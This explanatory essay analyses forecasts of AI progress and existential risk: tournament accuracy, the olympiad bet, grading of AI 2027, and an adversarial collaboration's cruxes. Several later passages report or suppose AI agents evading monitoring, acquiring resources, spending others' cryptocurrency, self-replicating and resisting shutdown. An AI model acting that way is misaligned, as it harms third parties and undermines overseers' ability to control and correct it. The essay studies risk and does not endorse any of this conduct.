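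The largest attempt to connect the two is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 people answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were *superforecasters*, people with excellent forecasting records. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and in September 2025 the organisers published the scores in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

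Both groups underestimated AI progress. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities they had assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved. Three were scores on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and understanding long texts (QuALITY). The fourth, achieved in July 2025, was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for school students.

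| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Each ratio in the top four rows is a Bayes factor in favour of the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters'. If the four results were independent, the factors would multiply to about 65. But all four depended on how fast language models would improve, so the combined evidence is much weaker. This evidence is about the speed of progress, and someone can expect fast progress without expecting a catastrophe.

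Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual participants didn't beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule.

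The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether people who forecast well in the short run had different beliefs about long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero and none was significant, so neither worried nor unworried people can cite this tournament as proof that the better forecasters agree with them.

Short-run accuracy may still be related to being right about AI risk, because the mix of questions could have hidden a connection. Participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. For example, experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Anyone who expected all technology to advance quickly would have scored better on the AI questions and worse on the climate questions. If such people also worry more about AI,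 the two effects could cancel out in a single accuracy score.

The sample was also too small to detect a weak connection. With 169 people, a correlation has to be about 0.15 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The 38 questions also give only a rough measure of skill. If people's scores had a correlation of 0.5 with their underlying skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and beliefs about risk would appear in the data as 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, about the smallest the study could detect.

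Even a strong correlation would have shown only what accurate short-run forecasters believe about the rest of the century, and nobody can yet score those beliefs for accuracy.

### Forecasters who looked only at AI

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports forecasts from 421 participants, all on questions about AI. They predicted scores on several tests of AI very well. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, their median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. They did worse on AI's effects on the world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

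Participants who expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. This is another null result, but it concerns the timing of powerful AI rather than its danger. The survey could hardly test whether worried people forecast better, because three quarters of the participants gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

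Epoch AI also explains how people with very different expectations can be equally accurate. Someone may expect AI's test scores to rise quickly but think the tests reveal little about how close AI is to replacing human workers. The post gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AI able to replace human workers is decades away. They interpret the scores differently, so next year's scores won't settle their disagreement.

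*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most over the 18 months to October 2026. AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Those leaders can see unreleased models and partly control how fast their companies move, which helps them predict the next release but not whether a superintelligence would be safe.

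### The olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky had also made forecasts about an olympiad gold. In late 2021, while arguing about whether AI's final rise would be smooth or sudden, they looked for a nearer event on which they disagreed. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their forecasts. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the four olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%.

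Christiano wrote beforehand that if an AI won gold, he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a very sudden final rise from 30% to 50%. He would also count it as some evidence for Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict. But he thought the bet mainly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and that it had little bearing on deep facts about intelligence.

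In what is apparently his comment under the post, Yudkowsky emphasised how they had arrived at the question. He had first named several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends. Bets on these events would have tested their disagreement more directly, but Christiano thought it would be hard for Yudkowsky to win one before 2045 unless the world ended.

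After the 2025 olympiad, a prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result. Yudkowsky had given this outcome a probability of 0.16 and Christiano had given it 0.08, so the Bayes factor in Yudkowsky's favour is 2, which Christiano called "1 bit of epistemic credit". If no AI had won, the factor in Christiano's favour would have been only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1.

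Christiano first wrote that someone who had trusted the two equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight. One commenter thought a factor of 1.05 would be more reasonable, since neither man had put much effort into the question. Christiano basically agreed and moved the claim to a footnote. Another commenter gave 30% and explained it as "just an intuition". By the same arithmetic, this commenter gained almost as much credit over Yudkowsky (30/16, or about 1.9) as Yudkowsky gained over Christiano.

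The bet is even weaker evidence about catastrophe. To give it the greatest possible influence, suppose a gold had a 16% chance if Yudkowsky's theory of catastrophe is true and an 8% chance if it is false. Someone who gave the theory a 20% chance should then raise that to 33%. But Christiano also thinks AI could destroy humanity, so his 8% forecast doesn't assume that everything will be fine.

A looser connection is more realistic. Suppose that Yudkowsky's picture of AI *progress* is 60% likely to be right if his theory of catastrophe is true and 40% likely if it is false, and that Christiano's picture is right otherwise. The gold then had these probabilities:

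- if the theory is true, 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.08 = 12.8%;
- if the theory is false, 0.4 × 0.16 + 0.6 × 0.08 = 11.2%.

The Bayes factor is about 1.14, which raises the 20% only to about 22%. Raising it to 80% would take 21 independent results of this strength.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, contains far more forecasts than the bet, and its authors have graded many of them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the scenario had AI scoring 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule, including that AI agents would be useful for coding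 but still unreliable. The leading American AI company was at most two months ahead of its American rivals, compared with the three to nine months predicted.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, but they seem not to have chosen a flattering measure. A simple average of the 15 predictions would have given them 75%, but they averaged over categories instead because 7 of the predictions were about computing power. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment from autumn 2025, was more favorable and put progress only about a month behind the scenario.

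In their August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to 70–90%. They found the section on early 2026, which covered coding automation, very accurate. The section on mid-2026 was less accurate. It described China's government consolidating the country's AI projects and making computing power a high priority, which they think they would have heard about if it had happened. Their largest numerical error was about how much the public would care about AI.

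Lifland and Kokotajlo use the grades to adjust the dates in the rest of the scenario, in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. The scenario starts this process in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, those 21 months become 32, and the process would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030. By August, with the pace at about 75%, the same method put full automation of coding in mid-2027. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident in his forecast because three other methods had given similar dates. In February, though, he and Lifland had doubted that anyone could be very sure by the end of 2026 whether the process would begin in 2027.

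This method assumes that the scenario is wrong only about speed. Accurate predictions about revenue and coding support that assumption for the automation of AI research. They give much less support to what the scenario says about whether AIs will develop dangerous aims and whether people will keep control of them. Someone who expected AI to progress rapidly and people to keep fixing its faults could have made the same revenue predictions. The scenario's prediction that training agents on success would give them goals based on success is more relevant here, because it concerns the agents' motives.

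One graded prediction shows that a forecaster's score and the theory's probability can move in opposite directions. *AI 2027* said that by late 2025, models in ordinary use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as Sydney unless users encouraged them. Lifland and Kokotajlo list Grok's "MechaHitler" episode as a possible counterexample, though users had partly prompted it. If it counts, the authors lose credit as forecasters because a model behaved worse than they had expected, which hardly makes their worries less plausible.

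### When accuracy should carry over

A good short-run record should affect someone's view of catastrophe if the same model of AI produced both forecasts and if rivals predicted something different in the short run. Let M be the claim that the forecaster's model is right, N the near-term result they predicted, and C catastrophe. If N bears on C only through M, the laws of probability give

P(C | N) − P(C) = [P(C | M) − P(C | not M)] × [P(M | N) − P(M)].

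The first bracket measures how much the forecaster's model bears on whether there will be a catastrophe. It is zero if the forecaster uses one model to predict test scores and an unrelated one to predict catastrophe. The second bracket measures how much the result supports the model. It is zero if rival models gave the result the same probability.

Suppose that a model has a 50% chance of being right, and that the observed result was three times as likely if the model is right as if it is wrong. The result raises the model's chance of being right to 75%. If catastrophe has a probability of 40% when the model is right and 10% when it is wrong, the overall probability of catastrophe rises from 25% to 32.5%. If those two probabilities are instead 26% and 24%, the same forecasting success raises the overall probability only from 25% to 25.5%.

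In the tournament, for example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that AGI would exist by 2030, as judged by Nick Bostrom, and experts gave 9%. Views about the speed of progress presumably influenced both these forecasts and the ones about test scores, and the two groups differed on both, so the results so far are a good reason to prefer the experts' 9%. A superforecaster who considers catastrophe unlikely because they think AGI is far away should also become more worried, but one who expects people to control AGI whenever it arrives has much less reason to change their mind. The institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration brought worried and unworried forecasters together to look for near-term events that would change their minds.

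A prediction can meet both conditions and still be hard to score. In the 2021 dialogue, Yudkowsky tentatively suggested that AI trained by current methods, if it lacked much general intelligence, would stay worse at science than even the least able humans. Ngo expected such systems to do better. Yudkowsky's suggestion came from his view of general intelligence, which is also part of his case for catastrophe. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found by working with Claude would count against his suggestion only if Claude lacks much general intelligence, and the two men had not agreed on how to tell whether an AI lacks it.

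Forecasting skill on one kind of question may also not carry over to another kind that looks similar. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes AI systems that now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash, and the systems did significantly worse. The central claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is also conditional, and nobody has a track record of forecasting what superintelligences do.

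*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* similarly objects that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI don't come from any validated model or method, unlike almost every other numerical forecast people encounter. The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030, which should show whether people who were accurate over three years are also accurate over eight, and whether the most accurate of them hold different views about extinction.

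## Starting probabilities and how far near-term events move them

Using Bayes' rule requires a prior probability. For house fires, people can take one from insurers' records. No such records exist for AI catastrophe, so people base their prior on something they consider similar, and that choice can matter more than anything they have since observed. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together two groups whose odds of catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of hundreds, and they still differed by that much after two months of discussion.

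### Two comparisons

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. This assumption can give a low prior for extinction. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives an event that has not occurred in n periods a probability of 1/(n + 2) of occurring in the next one. *Homo sapiens* has survived for roughly 3,000 centuries, so the rule puts the chance of extinction in the coming century at about 0.03%.

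One objection is that only surviving species can estimate their risk from their own history, and that history never includes their extinction. But mammal species generally last about a million years, which implies an even lower risk per century, so this bias is not the main problem. A more serious objection is that nothing more intelligent than humans existed in those past centuries, and the sceptics expected that to change this century. Their median probability that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. The sceptics replied that new technologies usually take longer to spread than enthusiasts expect. They gave a 20% chance that such an AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used.

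The concerned group based its starting probability on what happened when a more intelligent species arrived. As humans spread across the world, large mammals died out on most continents. This comparison concerns greater intelligence, the feature that makes AI new, but the probability it gives depends heavily on which cases one counts. Most species that humans have encountered still exist, and rats have thrived because of us. One sceptic, under the alias Blake, asked who would bother to hunt down every last cockroach. Riley, in the concerned group, expected people to die partly as a side effect of an AI taking energy and materials for huge building projects, which is closer to how humans have done most of their damage. The comparison is also imperfect because developers choose how to train an AI, while mammoths had no influence over what humans wanted.

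People can check a comparison like this against the historical record. One concerned participant had relied on what happened to other human species after *Homo sapiens* appeared. They found that the record was less bleak than they had expected and cut their forecast from 22.9% to 17.5%, for reasons unrelated to present-day AI.

Someone who is unsure which comparison to use can average them. Suppose the slow-change comparison gives 0.03% and the species comparison gives 50%. With only 10% of the weight on the species comparison, the average is about 5%. The average falls to 0.12%, the median sceptic's final estimate, only if the species comparison gets about 0.2% of the weight. A sceptic with an estimate that low must therefore be almost certain that the species comparison is irrelevant, or think it implies a risk far below 50%. But anyone can invent a frightening comparison and demand some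 weight for it, so the weight should depend on whether the old and new cases share a cause.

How people break up the problem also affects their starting probability. Teshi, another concerned participant, noticed that sceptics tended to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities. Four steps at 50% each give a 6% chance of extinction. Concerned people tended to list the things that must go right for humanity to survive. Three of those at 50% each give a 12.5% chance of survival, and so an 87.5% chance of extinction. Both calculations are valid if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, so at least one list must contain wrong probabilities or include a step that isn't necessary.

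### The record of failed prophecies

Sceptics also point out that people have often wrongly predicted disaster. Blake mentioned Y2K, the fear that computers would fail in January 2000 because many stored years as two digits. This example is weaker than it looks, because repairs costing governments and companies hundreds of billions of dollars were part of the reason so little went wrong.

Every past prophecy of human extinction has failed, but nobody would be left to record a correct one. Still, the failures show that people predict the end of the world even when it isn't coming, which makes their predictions weak evidence. Suppose that a technology that will cause a catastrophe attracts such predictions 95% of the time, and a harmless one attracts them 50% of the time. Hearing a prediction then has a Bayes factor of only 1.9, which would raise a prior of 0.03% to just under 0.06%. This is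 a good reason not to become much more worried just because other people are, but it doesn't justify going below the prior, because failed prophecies about other things are not evidence that AI is safe.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project also suspected that people who work on AI safety are biased, because if they are right about the danger, they are among the most important people in history. A superforecaster, by contrast, has little to lose by moving from 0.1% to 2%. This is another reason to discount what worried people say.

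Another commenter listed things that have never happened. For example, nobody has built an AI as capable as a human, and no technology has been able to kill everyone. On this view, sceptics can appeal to the past, and anyone who expects a break with it has the burden of proof. This is fair up to a point, but the sceptics in the project already expected one of the largest of these breaks.

### Eight weeks of discussion

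The 2023 project followed the institute's larger 2022 tournament, whose accuracy scores came out in 2025. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the tournament's specialists and superforecasters discussed the risks for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much. Critics suggested that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments for worrying about these risks.

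To test this, the institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned people for an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts, and all had given less than a 1% chance of extinction from AI in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them. Because the organisers chose people who strongly disagreed, the gap between these groups is wider than the gap between typical experts and superforecasters. In the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

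The participants spent April and May 2023 reading, forecasting and arguing online. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other group in which they tried to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

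The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited policy, mostly because politicians and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after GPT-4's release. So this small convergence came partly from the news rather than the discussion.

One sceptic started at one in a hundred million but estimated a 50% chance of changing the forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards. Under conservation of expected evidence, this meant the forecast was already too low, so the sceptic raised it tenfold. The sceptic then raised it tenfold again, admitting that the second increase had "very little in the way of logic" behind it.

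Rosenberg and colleagues organise their findings around four possible explanations for the disagreement:

1. *The groups had not engaged with or understood each other.* They found moderate evidence against this. Each group could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other group did.
2. *The groups expected different things to happen by 2030.* This explained little, because most of the disagreement remained whatever answer they assumed to any one near-term question.
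3. *The groups expected different things in the longer run.* They found substantial evidence for this. The groups agreed much more about a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period.
4. *The groups saw the world differently in ways that go beyond AI.* This seemed to be true as well. They disagreed about how far to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, and about whose judgement to trust. The evidence consists mainly of what participants wrote, so it is looser than the evidence on the other three.

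Converting the forecasts to odds makes the third finding clearer. In this table, a *bit* is one doubling of the odds, and "a severe outcome" means that AI causes extinction, halves the population or leaves people with very low well-being.

| Outcome | Sceptics | Concerned | Ratio of odds | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 208 | 7.7 |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 47 | 5.5 |
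| A severe outcome by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| A severe outcome within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.6 | 0.6 |

Much of the disagreement was about timing and about whether almost *everyone* would die. The median sceptic gave 2450 as the year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median concerned participant gave 2045. Many sceptics considered their own risk estimates worryingly high. One said that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance.

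### What the answer to a question is worth

The participants and organisers suggested about 250 *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change people's minds about the risk. The organisers turned some of these into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and 4 for forecasts of about an hour. For each question, participants estimated the probability that an event C would happen, usually by 2030, and the probability of catastrophe (U) if it did. The organisers used these answers to calculate the probability of U if C did not happen.

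To compare the questions, they needed a measure of how far a belief has moved. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a yes-or-no question is

D(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

If p is the right probability, D is how much someone's expected score improves when they move from q to p, where the score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happens. The *value of information* of a question is the average improvement over its two possible answers:

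VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C)‖P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C)‖P(U)).

In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, she will raise her 20% to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. With logarithms to base 2, the two divergences are 0.0265 and 0.0088 bits, so

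VOI = 0.35 × 0.0265 + 0.65 × 0.0088 ≈ 0.015 bits.

Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would give her 0.72 bits of information on average, and this question would give her about 2% of that. This is similar to the concerned group's best near-term questions. When the organisers instead used each participant's own best question, the median was 5.3% for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics.

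A question can be informative to two people without bringing them closer together. The *value of discrimination* measures how much their disagreement should shrink. If they give U the probabilities a and b, their disagreement is

J(a, b) = D(a‖b) + D(b‖a),

which simplifies to (a − b) × log(odds of a / odds of b). In other words, it is the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in bits. Then

VOD = J now − [w × J if C + (1 − w) × J if not C],

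where w is a compromise between their two probabilities for C, found by taking the geometric mean of their odds. A negative value means that they should expect to disagree more once they know the answer.

The question that did best at bringing the groups together was whether the evaluator METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can make effective plans to replicate themselves, acquire resources, and evade being switched off when operating "in the wild". Blake and Yael, a concerned participant, were the median pair when ranked by the share of their disagreement that this question should remove. Blake thought a yes was 15% likely and Yael 31.5%, which makes w about 22%.

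| Answer | Blake | Yael | Gap in points | Gap in bits | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 7.2 | 1.64 |
| Yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 7.6 | 2.31 |
| No | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 6.9 | 1.33 |

The expected disagreement is 0.22 × 2.31 + 0.78 × 1.33, or about 1.55, roughly 5% less than 1.64. Rosenberg and colleagues describe this as closing 1.2 of the 22.7 points between the pair. Averaging the gap in points directly gives 21.7, a fall of about 1.0. By either calculation, about 95% of the disagreement would remain after the pair learned the answer to one of the best questions that 22 people could find in two months.

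The table also shows that a yes would widen the gap between Yael and Blake. A no would narrow it, because Yael would become less worried, while Blake's estimate would barely change either way. The median sceptic would react much more strongly to a yes, going from 0.1% to 1%, but thought a yes only 1% likely.

Concerned participants disagreed about what a yes would imply. Xander would have added 10 points to his risk estimate because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner. Zoe would have been slightly less worried because a yes would mean evaluators were good enough to catch the behaviour.

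Some popular questions had no value to the median person in either group, including whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year until 2030 and whether the US government would require testing before release. Of the questions that would be settled by 2030, the most valuable to each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. But learning the answer would be expected to widen the gap between the groups, mostly because concerned people would become more worried if the researchers didn't change their minds.

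### Finding better questions

The participants may not have found the right questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a more systematic way to look for them. They asked 21 experts and 3 superforecasters to name an event that was at least 10% likely and would greatly change their estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. Each interviewee then imagined that the event had happened and named a later one, which produced a branching series of events. The researchers turned these into 75 precise questions and compared 13 of them with 10 of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites.

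For questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews had, on average, nine times the value of information of the popular ones (p = 0.025). For later dates, the ratio was eleven but not statistically significant. Nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than all 10 popular ones. The most informative question due by 2030 was whether AI systems would seriously restrict people's lives, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. Its value of information was 3.6% of an oracle's. The most informative popular question, whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the main problems of aligning a superintelligence, reached 0.28%.

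These figures come from only eight forecasters, nearly all of them superforecasters and relatively sceptical about AI risk, who made many of their estimates very quickly. A different eight might rank the questions differently. The ratio is also large partly because the popular questions had so little value, since websites don't choose questions for their bearing on extinction. The method seems to find better questions, but even the best one, which concerned AI killing large numbers of people by 2050 and governments failing to respond properly, had only 6.3% of the value of an oracle.

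The interviewers also noticed that experts tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events rather than likelier, less dramatic ones. Dramatic events are useful as warnings, but the answer to a question about whether one will happen is most likely no, and people usually learn little from that.

Nobody in either project measured how answers to a whole set of questions would change the gap between the two sides. If ten unrelated questions each removed 5% of the remaining disagreement, about 60% of the original disagreement would be left. Real questions would probably overlap, which would leave even more.

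### Why the gap persists

Bayes' rule explains much of this persistence. Let O₁ and O₂ be the two groups' odds, and let B₁ and B₂ be the Bayes factors they assign to an observation. Afterwards, the ratio of their odds is

(O₁ / O₂) × (B₁ / B₂).

The final medians of 20% and 0.12% correspond to odds of 0.25 and about 0.0012, a ratio of 208, or 7.7 bits. If both groups interpret the evidence the same way, B₁ and B₂ are equal and cancel out, so the ratio stays at 208 however strong the evidence is.

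| Shared Bayes factor | Concerned | Sceptics | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new evidence | 20% | 0.12% | 20 |
| 10 against catastrophe | 2.4% | 0.012% | 2.4 |
| 10 for catastrophe | 71% | 1.2% | 70 |
| 208 for catastrophe | 98% | 20% | 78 |

The ratio does not always matter in practice. Shared evidence against catastrophe reduces both groups' probabilities to small numbers, and the groups might then support similar policies. Shared evidence for catastrophe initially widens the gap in percentage points. By the time the sceptics are as worried as the concerned group was at the start, the concerned group is almost certain of disaster. Only much stronger evidence would bring both groups close to 100%.

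The ratio between the groups' odds can change only if they read the evidence differently. The METR question is an example. The original medians were 25% for the concerned group and 0.1% for the sceptics, an odds ratio of about 333. If the answer were yes, the medians would be 25% and 1%, and the ratio would fall to 33. The sceptics' odds would rise tenfold because they had not expected such a result. The concerned group had partly expected one, so its median would not move. That would close more than 3 of the 8.4 bits between the groups.

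The same event can also widen disagreement if people interpret it differently. Participants considered the possibility that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten thought this would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some took such growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, while others took it as a sign that AI was becoming dangerously powerful. These disagreements also occurred within each group of people with similar priors, so this evidence wouldn't reliably bring even them into agreement.

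*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann that bears on whether reasonable people should stay this far apart. Under the theorem, rational people with identical priors must hold the same probabilities if their rationality and current probabilities are common knowledge among them. The participants saw each other's forecasts and still disagreed, so at least one of these conditions failed. Their priors probably differed, but they also doubted each other's reasoning. Only one sceptic said they raised their forecast because most other participants' forecasts were higher, and that person still ended up at 0.02%.

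Adversarial collaborations often change participants' beliefs only a little. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who described their own collaborations with opponents reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. The AI groups' limited movement is therefore weak evidence that either side was unusually unreasonable.

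### The first answers

Most of the questions from 2023 run until 2030, but AI has very probably settled one already. The question was whether an AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, and Alpöge proved it with Claude in November 2026. A panel has to decide whether prompts to an AI produced the key pieces of the proof, which is open to doubt because Alpöge supplied some of the ideas. But OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium problem, gives the panel a second reason to answer yes.

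The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, so the sceptics made the better forecast. The median concerned participant expected to put the risk of extinction at 20% if it happened and 23.75% if it didn't, while the median sceptic expected to put it at 0.12% and 0.10%. If these answers are a good guide, a major AI achievement should have barely changed either group's estimate of that risk.

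A yes on the METR question is harder to reach. In the 2026 incidents, OpenAI's agents attacked another company, spent someone else's cryptocurrency and weakened their own monitoring. These actions are relevant to acquiring resources and evading control, but they aren't enough alone for a yes. An evaluator would have to conclude that models can do all three things on the question's list, including replicating themselves and avoiding deactivation outside a controlled setting. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought one of the criteria was much harder than the rest. For a leading model that runs on specialised hardware, meeting it would be a job for a whole team of human engineers.

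Another question, closer to what happened in 2026, was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI that had cost at least $10 million after it sought power. The sceptics gave this a 5% chance and the concerned group 30%. Qualifying behaviour includes hacking and taking control of a cryptocurrency wallet. OpenAI's agents behaved much like this, so the answer may depend on whether retraining or restricting a model counts as trying to disable it. A yes would have raised the median sceptic's probability of catastrophe only to 0.2%.

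People may not change their forecasts as they said they would. Concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet a few cut them substantially during the project because policymakers had started to take notice, one from 60% to 30%. Their answers also changed when they had more time to think. Asked for the risk if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first, the median concerned participant said 37% when given ten minutes and 17%, which is below the group's starting point, when given about an hour. Some presumably came to think that such disasters would frighten governments into acting.

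Forecasters' predictions of how their own views will change are therefore a shaky basis for judging how much near-term events should matter. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking these predictions as the questions begin to resolve in 2030, by comparing how much forecasters' views change with how much they expected them to.

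## How much weight an argument can carry without tests

If present observations fit two theories almost equally well, a person's confidence in either depends mostly on arguments. The two groups in the 2023 project disagreed about how much to trust long theoretical arguments. Ngo and Yudkowsky had much the same disagreement in 2021 about a theory of rational choice that supports a large part of Yudkowsky's case.

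### Ngo's request for a prediction

*Expected utility theory* describes an agent that gives every possible outcome o a value, its utility U(o), and estimates how probable each outcome is after each action a. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility,

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where the sum covers all the outcomes. One argument for the theory is that agents who depart from it can lose money for nothing. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples would pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps would hold the original fruit and have three pennies fewer.

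Yudkowsky expects very capable AIs to roughly fit this description. An AI that steadily prefers some futures to others has a reason to gain resources and to stop people from switching it off, almost whatever it prefers. In the dialogue, Ngo asked which successful predictions supported the theory. He thought it would be very strange if a theory that makes such strong claims about things nobody can check yet had no implications for anything people can check now.

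Yudkowsky replied that such predictions are rare because people have usually made them already for shallower reasons. He compared expected utility theory to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. Organisms could have wanted to roll down hills instead, so this is a prediction even though it sounds like common sense. Expected utility theory similarly predicts that people want some things more than others, and that someone who wants money will look for a way around a rule that stops them from making it. He said his forecast of catastrophe relied on nothing more exotic than this.

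Ngo accepted that fitting known facts is evidence for a theory. But he thought people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits what they already know, and that advance predictions were about the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky answered that for general intelligence there are "only two major datapoints", natural selection and humans. He said people can either work out what their theories imply about those two or profess modesty and rely on theories they never state. Ngo thought the shortage of data made it worse that the theory had not produced a successful new prediction about either.

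Yudkowsky is right that people often have to act on a few facts they already know. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest who guesses which way is north, and he agreed that he shouldn't walk as confidently as if he had a map. He said that in thermodynamics he would simply call the other side's machine impossible, but that with AI he says how things look and stays alert for a miracle. That attitude is sensible but hard to reconcile with his public statements a few months later that catastrophe was virtually certain.

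He also accused Ngo of applying the standard selectively. Ngo had recommended an essay by Christiano on the pace of AI progress without asking what its theories had predicted, though much of the essay explains why those theories need not fit even the known history of human evolution. The complaint is fair, because a rule that lowers confidence in untested theories of doom must do the same for untested theories of safety.

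The evidence from humans is also less clear than Yudkowsky suggested. One commenter on the dialogue noted that some people care more about helping or respecting particular people than about steering the world towards an outcome, and that they accept correction fairly easily.

### Values inside a bacterium

Another commenter, probably the alignment researcher John Wentworth, offered a prediction of the kind Ngo wanted. A bacterium can often turn a substance A into B and B back into A, but it shouldn't waste energy doing both at once. Wentworth generalised this to the cell's whole chemistry. At any given time, we should be able to assign every substance a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products.

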